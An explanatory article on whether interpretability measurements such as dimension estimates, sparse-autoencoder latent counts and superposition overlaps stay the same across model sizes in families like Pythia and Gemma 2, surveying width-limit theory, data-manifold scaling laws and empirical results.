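# Do Internal Geometry and Interpretability Measurements Stay the Same Across Model Sizes in One Family?

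## What it means for a measurement to stay the same across model sizes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers tend to release language models in several sizes, and interpretability researchers, who study the models' internals, mostly work on the smaller ones. They estimate how many dimensions the internal states fill, how many features a layer holds, or which components a given answer depends on. They have to test whether such a measurement would come out the same in a larger model. The answer also depends on which meaning of "the same" they use, because a result can satisfy one and fail another.

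### Model families and what grows with size

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a small network called an MLP, which processes every position separately. A model family is a set of models that share an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in size.

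Size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Developers add parameters by making a model wider or deeper, or by giving it more heads. Width, written d, is the number of coordinates in the hidden state, the vector that stands for a token inside the model. Depth is the number of layers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, and the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*, list these quantities for two open families, and they do not rise in step:

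| Model | Width | Layers | Attention heads | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 24 | 16 | 300 billion |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 8 | 300 billion |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 26 | 8 | 2 trillion |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 42 | 16 | 8 trillion |

Gemma-2-9B is 1.56 times as wide and 1.62 times as deep as Gemma-2-2B, and has about four times as many parameters outside the vocabulary table. Pythia-1B is twice as wide as Pythia-410M but has fewer layers and half the heads, so a measurement could differ between them because of width, depth or head count.

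Families also differ in how tightly their makers controlled the training. Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on the same texts in the same order. The original models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and later additions go down to 14 million, the smallest size in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024). Training varied more within Gemma 2, where the 9B model was trained on four times as much text as the 2B. Both were trained by distillation, which means imitating the output probabilities of a larger model, whereas the 27B was trained directly on text. A difference in a measurement between the 2B and the 9B may therefore come from training rather than size, and an agreement could in principle hide effects of size and training that cancel out.

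Comparisons across families are harder still. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three kinds of circuit (sets of connected components that together produce some behaviour) in six models. The type of attention predicted a circuit's structure better than the parameter count did. Circuits were concentrated in one or two heads in models with grouped-query attention, where heads share some of their components, but spread more widely in models of comparable size with ordinary attention. Six models is a small sample, and models with different attention usually differ in other ways too. Still, someone comparing a small model with one type of attention to a large model with the other might well attribute a difference to size when size has little to do with it.

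### What researchers measure

The residual stream is the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its state after any layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. No operation in the stream singles out individual coordinates, so the 17th coordinate in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Comparing models also requires pairing their layers, which researchers usually do by relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total. For example, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained their largest analysis tools on layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B and on layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B. In both models, these layers are roughly a fifth, a half and three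 quarters of the way up.

If a researcher runs many texts through a model and records the hidden state at one layer, each text becomes a point in a space with d coordinates. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation this way, as a table with one row per input and one column per coordinate. The points form a cloud with distances, clusters and two kinds of dimension, intrinsic and linear. A curled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two coordinates locate any spot on it, but a linear dimension of three, because the curled sheet extends in three straight directions. A common estimate of linear dimension is the participation ratio, a soft count of the directions in which the cloud spreads widely.

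Many researchers suspect that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, a hypothesis known as superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to separate these directions. It learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary entries latents to distinguish them from the features that the model itself may use, so a count of latents is not necessarily a count of the model's features. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B that *HalluSAE* (2026) used to detect fabricated answers, L0 is between 25 and 42, out of 131,072 latents. But L0 partly reflects how strongly the researcher penalised activity when training the SAE. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) estimates that the right L0 for one layer of Gemma-2-2B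 is around 200 to 250, and finds that most public SAEs are below 100 and that a wrong L0 leads an SAE to learn wrong features.

Attribution measures how much each component contributes to an output. Activation patching does this directly by running the model on one prompt, replacing a single component's activation with the one it had on a contrasting prompt, and recording how much the output score changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each activation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) explain in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that this estimate assumes the output changes in a straight line as the activation changes, but the response to a full replacement is often curved. In their illustration on the small model GPT-2, four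 components accounted for 80% of the total error. If attribution patching gives different results for two model sizes, the difference might therefore come from estimation error rather than from the models.

### Five meanings of "invariant"

A researcher might count the directions that carry most of the variance in each of two hypothetical models, Small with a width of 1,000 and Large with a width of 2,000.

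The count is 300 in both models, so its value stays the same, but its proportion to width does not, since 300 is 30% of the width in Small and 15% in Large. If Large had given 600, the proportion would have stayed the same and the value would have changed. People could reasonably call either result invariant, but the two suggest opposite explanations. A constant count suggests that something outside the model, perhaps the texts, fixes the number, while a constant fraction suggests that the representation spreads to fill the available width. Real pairs of models do not always separate the two claims well. If the count is 300 in Gemma-2-2B, equal value predicts 300 in Gemma-2-9B and equal proportion predicts about 467, and an estimate with an error of 25% can hardly decide between them.

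A measurement often gives many numbers instead of one. Suppose it gives three texts scores of 1, 2 and 3 in Small, and gives the same texts 6, 4 and 2 in Large. Dividing each set by its mean produces the same three values, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The distributions therefore have the same shape after rescaling, which is the third thing "invariant" can mean. The original scores still differ, and the text with the lowest score in Small has the highest in Large.

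The fourth meaning is equal ordering, which can hold even when the distributions have different shapes. If Large had given 1, 2 and 30, for example, the ranking would still match perfectly. Someone who wants to use a small model to pick out the texts or components that matter in a large one needs equal ordering. Comparing the order also requires corresponding items in both models. This is simple for texts, because both models can process the same ones, but heads and latents have to be matched first.

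In the fifth meaning, the whole cloud of points has the same geometry up to some transformation. The strength of this claim depends on which transformations are allowed. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so two clouds that match up to rotation also agree on every statistic that depends only on distances. Small and Large have different widths, so researchers must first equalise the number of coordinates or else compare the distances between points directly. A general linear map may stretch some directions and squeeze others. Suppose four texts sit at the corners of a square in Small and at the corners of a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide in Large. A linear map can turn the square into the rectangle, but a rotation can't, even with uniform rescaling. The two models then have the same geometry up to a linear map, even though the participation ratio, an estimate of dimension,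 falls from 2 in Small to about 1.02 in Large.

Researchers have disagreed about which transformations should count as leaving a representation the same. One argument for including any invertible linear map is that the next layer could undo it, so the network's behaviour would not change. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) reply that training is sensitive to such maps. They add that activations vary most along similar directions in networks with different random starting weights, and that a measure unaffected by stretching would miss this similarity. They prefer to allow only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

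Kornblith and colleagues also prove that once a representation has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, every measure that is unaffected by linear maps gives the same score to all representations of full rank. With 2,000 tokens, barring degenerate cases, some linear map therefore carries the Gemma-2-2B cloud exactly onto the Gemma-2-9B cloud, and a map would fit random points just as well. A measurement's null baseline is the score it gives when the things compared have no real relation, and here that score is already perfect.

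All five claims require that every model be measured with the same texts, lengths, token positions, sample sizes and tool settings. Some tool settings can't be fully matched. For example, an SAE with 131,072 latents has 57 latents per dimension of model width in Gemma-2-2B and 37 in Gemma-2-9B, so a researcher can match the number of latents or its ratio to width, but not both.

### Why small models carry so much weight

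Interpretability needs access to a model's internals, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for it. That leaves models with public weights, and researchers mostly choose small ones. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74,029 papers on language processing and found that the open-weight models used had a median size of 8 billion parameters. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) looked at 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. That survey is now two years old and small models have improved since, so the 40% threshold is dated, though researchers may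 still favor small models.

The computing power and storage needed to train SAEs explain much of this. To train theirs, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. They covered every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B but only three layers of the 27B model.

How much a researcher can learn about a large model from a small one depends on how far models converge. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where different models arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, where the representations also converge. They find decent support for the weak version in recurring attention patterns, features and circuits. The evidence for the strong version is mostly similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. If only the weak version holds,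 a researcher may find the same kind of circuit in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters but still have to locate it separately in each.

### Trott's axes for mechanisms

Numbers are one kind of finding, and mechanisms are another. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M link adjectives to their nouns. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job in another model, or even in the same model retrained from different starting weights. What, then, could carry over? Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which a claim about a mechanism might generalize:

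- Functional. Components that do the same job exist in each model, wherever they sit.
- Developmental. They emerge at a similar point in training, for instance after 2 billion tokens.
- Positional. They occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- Relational. They connect to other components in the same way, for instance by always following a layer with a certain other kind of head.
- Configurational. They correspond to a particular region or structure in the space of weights or activations.

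Trott treats the functional axis as the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary one. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence that two circuits are alike. Circuits can agree more on one axis than on another. In Trott's test on small Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token were consistent in when they appeared but much less consistent in where they appeared.

These axes specify which property of a mechanism to compare, and the five meanings of invariance still apply to the comparison. For example, "always at layer 3" is a claim of equal value, while "always halfway up" is a claim of equal proportion. At most one of these can be true of a mechanism across models with 26 and 42 layers. The axes suit circuits better than they suit measurements such as a dimension estimate, which is taken at a given layer and point in training but has no function to match.

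Trott argues that researchers would still need to generalize even if automated tools soon find circuits directly in every new model, because they would have a great many circuits and need terms to describe how the models differ. Choosing the reference class is a harder problem. A finding comes from one model with a particular architecture, dataset and starting weights, and it is unclear which population that model represents. The available models are not a random sample either, since developers build most of them for particular research or commercial purposes. Working within one family gives a narrower, definite population, but a regularity across its sizes may hold only in that family.

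## What theory predicts when a model is made wider

A regularity across the sizes of one family is more credible when there is a theoretical reason to expect it. Theorists have proposed several reasons, but they disagree about which measurements should stay the same. Nearly all of this theory covers changes in width alone, with depth, head count and training data held fixed. It therefore does not fully describe the step from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, where those change too.

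### Networks that approach a limit as they widen

Developers choose how large the random starting weights are and how far each weight moves at every training step (the learning rate). Both choices usually have to change with width, and theorists call the rule for changing them a parametrization. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a large class of these rules as width goes to infinity. They proved that if training neither diverges nor stalls, each rule leads to exactly one of two limits. In a kernel limit, the hidden representations stay essentially as they were before training, and the network learns only by recombining them. In a feature-learning limit, the hidden representations themselves change during training.

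Standard parametrization draws the starting weights with a spread of about 1/√d, where d is the width, and uses one learning rate for the whole network. The updates to the output weights line up with the activations they multiply, so the d small changes add up instead of cancelling, and the output moves by about d times the change in a single weight. The learning rate therefore has to shrink as 1/d to keep the change in the output from growing with width. At that rate the hidden activations of a very wide network hardly move, which puts it in the kernel limit. Yang and Hu's alternative, the maximal update parametrization (μP), rescales the input and output layers, for example by starting the output weights with a spread of 1/d instead of 1/√d. Every layer can then learn as much as stability allows, and the largest stable learning rate no longer depends on width.

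In the limit, the coordinates of a hidden state behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution. Individual coordinates still have no counterparts in another model, but any average over coordinates approaches a fixed value as the width grows. The inner product of two texts' hidden states, divided by the width, is such an average. If two wide models agree on all these inner products, their clouds of points are the same except for a rotation and an overall scale, so they have the same participation ratio. If the hypothetical models Small and Large were both near the limit, a participation ratio of 300 in Small would also be 300 in Large.

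Yang and Hu computed the limit exactly for Word2Vec, an early method that learns one vector per word. In the kernel limit, the vectors for US cities and states were essentially random. Under μP, cities and states separated more clearly as the network widened.

Whether networks of practical width are anywhere near the limit is an empirical matter. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image classifiers and transformers of many widths with μP, mostly without repeating any data. They compared the loss, the outputs on individual test items, the tables of inner products between hidden states, and the attention patterns. All of these converged as width grew, but the width required depended heavily on the task:

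| Task | Training | Width needed to be near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | one pass | about 4,000 |

The consistency broke down late in training on the harder tasks, ImageNet and language modeling. A narrow network tracks the wide ones for a while and then falls behind, so the width needed to stay near the limit grows with training time. Even on CIFAR, an easy task, repeating data kept the training loss from converging at any width Vyas and colleagues could try when they trained for many passes on 200,000 of the images, although the test loss did converge.

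Some of the gap between widths is random variation from the starting weights, which can be removed by averaging the outputs of many networks. But an averaged group of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrowness also causes a systematic error. Vyas and colleagues looked for its source in the matrix that governs how a training step changes a network's outputs. In their CIFAR-5m networks, the eigenvalues of this matrix were almost the same at every width, but the eigenvectors lined up differently with the task. The participation ratio is computed from a different matrix, but it depends only on eigenvalues, so it could match across two models whose important directions differ.

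These results may only partly carry over to released model families. Wikitext-103 has roughly 100 million words, whereas the Pythia models each trained on 300 billion tokens. If a transformer needs a width of 4,000 to stay near the limit for one pass through Wikitext-103, then Pythia-410M, with a width of 1,024, is probably far from that limit by the end of training. Vyas and colleagues also kept the number of attention heads fixed, but it generally varies within a model family. They caution that their result holds only for models trained for the same amount of time, and Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were not.

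However, most developers of large models use standard parametrization. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that such networks clearly learn features, and suggests finite width and larger learning rates as the explanation. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, tested two finite-width explanations and found them insufficient. They attribute the feature learning to cross-entropy, the loss function used to train language models. They prove for simple networks that, with this loss, the learning rate can shrink as slowly as 1/√d as the width d grows. At that rate, the logits (the raw output scores) grow without bound as the network widens, but the hidden activations stay stable and the hidden layers keep learning features at a rate that does not depend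 on width. In practice, the best learning rate often shrinks at about this pace.

So ordinary models may also have a feature-learning limit, which would make hidden-state measurements easier to compare across widths. Measurements expressed in logits, such as many attribution scores, are harder to compare. At that learning rate the logits grow as √d, so the scores could double between widths of 1,024 and 4,096 without any change in how the model works.

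### A dimension that belongs to the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, give a different reason for expecting a measurement to stay the same. They try to explain why a model's loss falls as a power of its parameter count N. Suppose that the differences between inputs that matter for the task lie along k independent directions, so that the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface (the data manifold). Sharma and Kaplan picture a network as dividing this surface into about N cells and fitting a flat piece to each one. Covering the surface takes about s^(−k) cells of side s, so s is about N^(−1/k). The error from fitting a flat piece to a smooth curve is proportional to s², and the loss is proportional to the square of that error, or s⁴. The loss should therefore fall as N^(−4/k).

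On this account, a larger model divides the same surface into smaller pieces. The intrinsic dimension k should therefore be the same at every size where the power law holds, as Sharma and Kaplan explicitly predict. They tested this on small "student" networks that learned to imitate a random "teacher" network. The dimension of the students' final hidden layer rose by about 10% from the smallest to the largest. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the dimension was also constant to within about 10%.

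The evidence for language models was much weaker. Their loss falls with an exponent of about 0.076, which implies a dimension of 4/0.076, or about 53. In 53 dimensions, halving the side of every cell takes 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) times as many parameters, which would explain why the loss falls so slowly. But Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. They argue that 4 divided by the exponent is only a lower bound on the dimension, because a model can exploit simple structure in the data and improve faster than the generic rate. Their measurement is consistent with this bound, but so many other values would be too that it is a weak test of the theory. Their estimator is also unreliable above a dimension of about 20, where it usually gives values that are too low. And since they measured only one size of GPT-2, they did not test whether the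 dimension stays constant across model sizes.

The figure depended heavily on the choice of texts. Sharma and Kaplan got 90 or more from the last tokens of 10,000 different texts, but only about 7 from 1,024 tokens of a single passage. Sampling tokens differently in two models could easily produce a larger difference than the theory rules out.

Even if the theory is right, it constrains the geometry very little. The curled sheet of paper from earlier could lie flat in one model and curl through many more straight directions in another while its intrinsic dimension stayed at two. Linear dimension, distances and the order of the texts can all change. Sharma and Kaplan also allow that the data may be shaped like a pancake, with a thin direction that only a very large model can resolve. The intrinsic dimension could then rise at some size, though they would expect the power law to end there too.

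### Superposition and overlaps that shrink with width

If models store more features than they have dimensions, width determines how badly the features interfere. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced a small model for studying this. Its input is a list of n feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The model is trained to compress the list into d numbers, which gives each feature a direction in d-dimensional space, and then reconstruct the list. When two directions overlap, the strength of one feature affects the reconstructed strength of the other. The final step sets negative values to zero, which removes much of this interference as long as few features are active at once.

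Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used this toy model to study how loss depends on width. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which influences the size of the weights during training. With weak superposition, the model gives directions to roughly the d most frequent features and ignores the rest, so the loss depends on the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, this total falls as d^(−(α−1)), so the effect of width depends on the data. With strong superposition, every feature gets a direction and the loss comes from overlaps between the directions. This loss falls as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies, though not when the frequencies drop off very steeply.

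Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along an axis, their overlap is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and its direction is random, so each square averages 1/d.

Training can do better than random directions, but only slightly. For v directions in a space of width d (Liu and colleagues write m for the width), the root-mean-square overlap can't be smaller than

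sqrt((v − d) / (d(v − 1))).

To see why, write all the overlaps in a v-by-v table, including each direction's overlap of 1 with itself. The table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to v. The squared entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at v²/d, when all d eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the v self-overlaps and dividing by the number of remaining entries, v(v − 1), gives the square of the bound. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root mean square, so the bound applies to it too.

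With 50,000 directions, about the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the bound is 0.0358 at a width of 768 and 0.0150 at 4,096. Random directions would give 0.0361 and 0.0156. At the bound, the mean squared overlap falls by a factor of 5.7 between the two widths. The directions are nearly perpendicular, at typical angles of about 88 and 89 degrees, but their small overlaps add up. If 50 features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps with another feature have random signs, the noise on that feature is typically about 0.25 at a width of 768 and 0.11 at 4,096.

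Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the final hidden state into one score per token. All the tokens had sizeable vectors, as strong superposition requires, and the mean squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/d. The loss fell with width as d^(−0.91), with an uncertainty of 0.04 on the exponent. This is close to the predicted exponent of 1, but the difference is more than twice the uncertainty. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit partly reflects depth. Slides for the paper give a formula with separate terms for width and depth, in which the width exponent is 0.98.

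The weakest step in the argument is the one from tokens to features, which the slides call a "naive mapping". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of the field, accept that the measurements support a particular reading of the output matrix, but not that this identifies why the loss falls throughout the network. A model presumably has features for grammar, topics and much else that correspond to no single token, and the output matrix does not show how many there are. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when someone alters the width or the statistics of the features.

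*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found that a model's width also affects whether every feature gets a direction. In one set of toy models with 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average, narrow models represented only some of the features and gave the others vectors of nearly zero length. As the width increased, the represented share rose continuously until it reached 100% at a critical width. This happens because ignoring a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, while representing it adds interference, which shrinks as the model widens. Below the critical width, representing every feature would add more loss through interference than it would remove.

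For n features with E active on average, the critical width is about E log(n/E), up to a constant factor, which gives 265 in the example above. The loss follows the 1/d law only beyond this width. A count of features should therefore rise with width at first and then stay at n. The number of features per dimension rises, peaks near the critical width, and then falls.

Nobody knows the values of n and E for a language model. If there were a million features with 100 active at a time, the formula would put the transition at a width of about 920, and the sizes of a single family could lie on both sides of it. The smaller models would then lack some features entirely. Guo and colleagues found that when features differ in frequency, the common ones get directions first, so a narrow model should hold mostly the common features of a wider one. *what makes larger models better* (2025), a set of talk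 notes, gives a hint of something similar. It compares four 8-layer transformers with widths from 128 to 768 and reports that features with a higher peak activation had closer matches at other widths. This is weak evidence, because peak activation is not the same as frequency and the comparison covers only four small models.

### Katta's argument from models of different shapes

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, adds the number of layers to the analysis and argues that two popular beliefs can't both be true. One is that superposition within each layer fully explains how models represent features. The other is that features are universal, in the strong sense that two models with the same training data and the same performance learn identical features.

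The argument starts from a finding about scaling laws, that performance depends mainly on the number of parameters and only weakly on the model's shape. Ignoring a constant factor, the parameter count is the width squared times the number of layers, so a developer can double the width and keep the same count by using a quarter of the layers. Suppose Model A has the width and depth of Pythia-410M, and both models have learned the same 240,000 features, divided evenly among the layers:

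| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Layers | 24 | 6 |
| Width² × layers | 25.2 million | 25.2 million |
| Hidden coordinates in all layers | 24,576 | 12,288 |
| Features per layer | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Features per coordinate | 9.8 | 19.5 |

Model B packs twice as many features into each coordinate as model A. Katta applies a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a mostly-zero list of numbers from a small number of measurements. If each feature is active with probability p, a layer can hold at most about 1/(p log(1/p)) recoverable features per coordinate. Katta concludes that the features in B must be rarer than those in A. But how often a feature occurs depends on the data, which is the same for both models. So either the two models have different features, or superposition is not a complete explanation.

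But the compressed-sensing result is only an upper bound. If features are active once in 1,000 tokens, the bound is about 145 features per coordinate, up to a constant factor, and both 9.8 and 19.5 are well below it. There is a contradiction only if the models are already close to the bound. A reader raised this point in the comments on *scaling laws and superposition*, the forum version of the note. Katta called it a great point and replied that models being close to the bound had been a default assumption.

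How close to full a model is also depends on how later layers read the features. Model B has four times as many features in each layer, and four times as many active at once, but only twice the width. Shi and colleagues explain that the required width grows in proportion to the number of active features if later layers can solve an optimization problem for every input, but with nearly the square of that number if a single linear map has to read every possible combination. In the linear case, B would need about 16 times the width that A needs. Katta's argument is therefore stronger if later layers read features purely linearly, although a model that only has to read typical combinations accurately might need less width.

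Transformers probably do not divide their features evenly among layers, because a feature written to the residual stream in an early layer can persist through all the later ones. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) gives evidence that most layers of a language model do similar work and reduce the error by averaging, which also fits poorly with each layer having its own share of the features. If every layer held all 240,000 features, the comparison would reverse, and Model B would have half as many features per coordinate as Model A.

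Equal performance is only approximate, too. The scaling-law study that Katta relies on found that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. With an exponent of 0.076, lowering the loss by 3% normally takes almost 50% more parameters, so the two models could well have learned somewhat different features. Doubling the width as in the table is a milder change of shape, so the gap might be smaller. Strong universality is doubtful anyway, since, as another commenter pointed out, small networks trained on modular addition find more than one algorithm that achieves minimal loss.

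Katta's contradiction therefore depends on several assumptions that may well be false. The arithmetic in the table is still useful for comparing models. If features are divided among layers, doubling the width and quartering the depth can preserve only one of the total number of features, the number per layer and the number per coordinate. Anyone who reports that a feature count is invariant therefore has to specify which count.

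### Which kinds of invariance the theories support

The theories support different senses of "the same", each under its own conditions:

| Theory | What should stay the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-network limit, with both models near it and equally trained | Geometry up to rotation and uniform scaling, and so also dimension estimates, the shape of the distance distribution and the ordering of distances | Individual coordinates; the size of the logits under standard parametrization |
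| Data manifold | The value of the intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension, distances, orderings |
| Superposition above the critical width | The number of represented features | Overlaps, which shrink as width grows |
| Superposition below the critical width | Which features come first, with common ones ahead of rare ones | The number of represented features |

Katta's argument supports no sense of invariance by itself, since it concerns which assumptions are compatible.

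An equal intrinsic dimension in two sizes would fit both the wide-network limit and the data-manifold account, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Linear dimension, measured by the participation ratio, is more informative. Near the wide-network limit, the participation ratio should be the same in both models, whereas superposition suggests that it should be the same fraction of the width. The overlap bound is reached exactly when all d eigenvalues are equal, and the participation ratio of the feature directions then equals the width. Directions close to the bound would therefore have a participation ratio of nearly 768 in one model and nearly 4,096 in the other. The hidden states would spread out in the same way if the features were independent and about equally common, but real features are not.

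These two predictions can both be correct at different widths. In the wide-network limit, width grows while the set of inputs stays fixed, but language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens. Liu and colleagues found that extra width keeps reducing the overlaps between token vectors, and while that continues, the geometry of those vectors has not reached a limit. Other measurements on the same models may have converged already, particularly those that depend on a few strong directions. None of the theories directly predicts how many directions have a causal effect on the output, so a claim that this number stops growing with size needs separate evidence.

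## Dimension estimates in small and large models

If the intrinsic dimension is a property of the data, it should be the same in every model size in a family. The participation ratio could stay constant or grow in proportion to width, depending on which theory better describes the models. Several groups have estimated dimensions in language models of different sizes. Their results depend a good deal on the estimator, so it helps to know what each one responds to.

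### Three estimators

TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", estimates intrinsic dimension from distances alone. For every point in the cloud, a researcher finds the distance r₁ to the nearest other point and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and divides r₂ by r₁. Suppose that the points lie on a k-dimensional surface that is nearly flat and evenly populated out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball of radius r₂. A ball with a radius x times smaller has x^k times less volume, so the chance that the ratio exceeds x is x^(−k). It follows that the natural logarithm of the ratio averages 1/k, and for n points the estimate is

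k = n / Σ log(r₂/r₁).

If the logarithms average 0.05, for example, the estimate is 20. Rotating or rescaling the cloud does not change the ratios, so models of different widths can be compared without alignment. But the ratios approach 1 as the dimension rises. Their median is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.017 in 40, so a small distortion of the distances can change a high estimate considerably. The Levina–Bickel estimator applies the same reasoning to more than two neighbours, and a newer variant called Gride uses the ratio of the distances to farther neighbours, such as the second and the fourth.

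Principal component analysis (PCA) measures linear dimension by counting how many perpendicular directions it takes to reach a chosen share of the hidden states' total variance, such as 99%. It subtracts the mean from all the hidden states and computes their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. The count starts with the direction that has the largest eigenvalue and continues in descending order.

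The participation ratio uses the same eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, but needs no cutoff:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the ratio only slightly but increases the matrix's rank to D + 1. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that a number of leading directions equal to the ratio typically covers 70–80% of the variance.

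As models get wider, one of the two linear measures can rise while the other barely changes. Suppose that half the variance in one model lies along a single direction, and 500 minor directions share the other half equally. The PCA count, the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the variance, is 491, and the participation ratio is about 4. In a wider model with 1,000 minor directions, the PCA count rises to 981 while the participation ratio stays at about 4.

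### Seven sizes of Pythia

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. They measured seven Pythia models, from 14M parameters (width 128) to 12B (width 5,120). Most of their texts came from an artificial grammar in which every sentence had 17 words in a fixed pattern. The pattern had slots for categories such as job, colour and animal, with 50 possible words for each category.

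The researchers count 12 independent choices in each sentence. To reduce this number without changing how often each word appears, they tied neighbouring words together so that, for example, a certain nationality always came with a certain job. Tying the words in twos, threes and fours left 6, 4 and 3 independent choices. They also made a copy of each dataset with the words of every sentence shuffled, which destroys its meaning. For each version, they drew five samples of 10,000 sentences, recorded the state of the last token at every layer, and averaged the dimension estimates over the layers. They then repeated the measurement on 17-word sequences from the Pile, the collection of natural text Pythia was trained on.

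The PCA count rose with width in a nearly straight line, with a correlation above 0.99 for every dataset. The TwoNN estimates were lower by about two orders of magnitude (tens rather than thousands in the larger models), and their slopes were close to zero. The last column below multiplies the TwoNN slope by the difference in width between the smallest and the largest model:

| Texts | PCA slope | TwoNN slope | TwoNN change from width 128 to 5,120 |
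|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 12 choices | 0.46 | 0.0023 | +11 |
| Grammar, 6 choices | 0.43 | 0.0011 | +5 |
| Grammar, 4 choices | 0.40 | 0.0009 | +4 |
| Grammar, 3 choices | 0.36 | −0.0003 | −1 |
| Grammar, 12 choices, shuffled | 0.62 | 0.0011 | +5 |
| The Pile | 0.81 | 0.0017 | +9 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is robust to model size. A slope of 0.0023 is small compared with 0.46, but because widths run into the thousands, it amounts to a rise of 9 or 11, which is not negligible for a quantity in the tens. None of the slopes for unshuffled grammar was statistically significant, but with only seven models, a test could easily miss a moderate trend. The slopes for shuffled text and the Pile were significant, and the correlation with width for the Pile was 0.95.

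The intrinsic dimension is much better described as the same across model sizes than as a fixed fraction of width, though on natural text it is only approximately the same. The data rule out a fixed fraction because width grew 40-fold and the intrinsic dimension did not grow nearly as much.

The linear dimension may grow in proportion to width partly because width limits the measurement. A PCA count can't exceed the width, so it can be at most 128 in the smallest model, and on the Pile it was close to the limit at every size. If natural text varies along many thousands of directions, each model has too few coordinates to represent them all separately, and the count will rise with width almost automatically.

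The 99% cutoff also makes the count depend on directions that carry very little variance, and a few coordinates with unusually large values, called "rogue dimensions", can lower it. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, fewer than 50 directions covered 99% of the variance of shuffled text, which Lee and colleagues attributed to rogue dimensions. A cutoff of 99.9% reduced the effect, but they kept 99% to use the same setting for all models.

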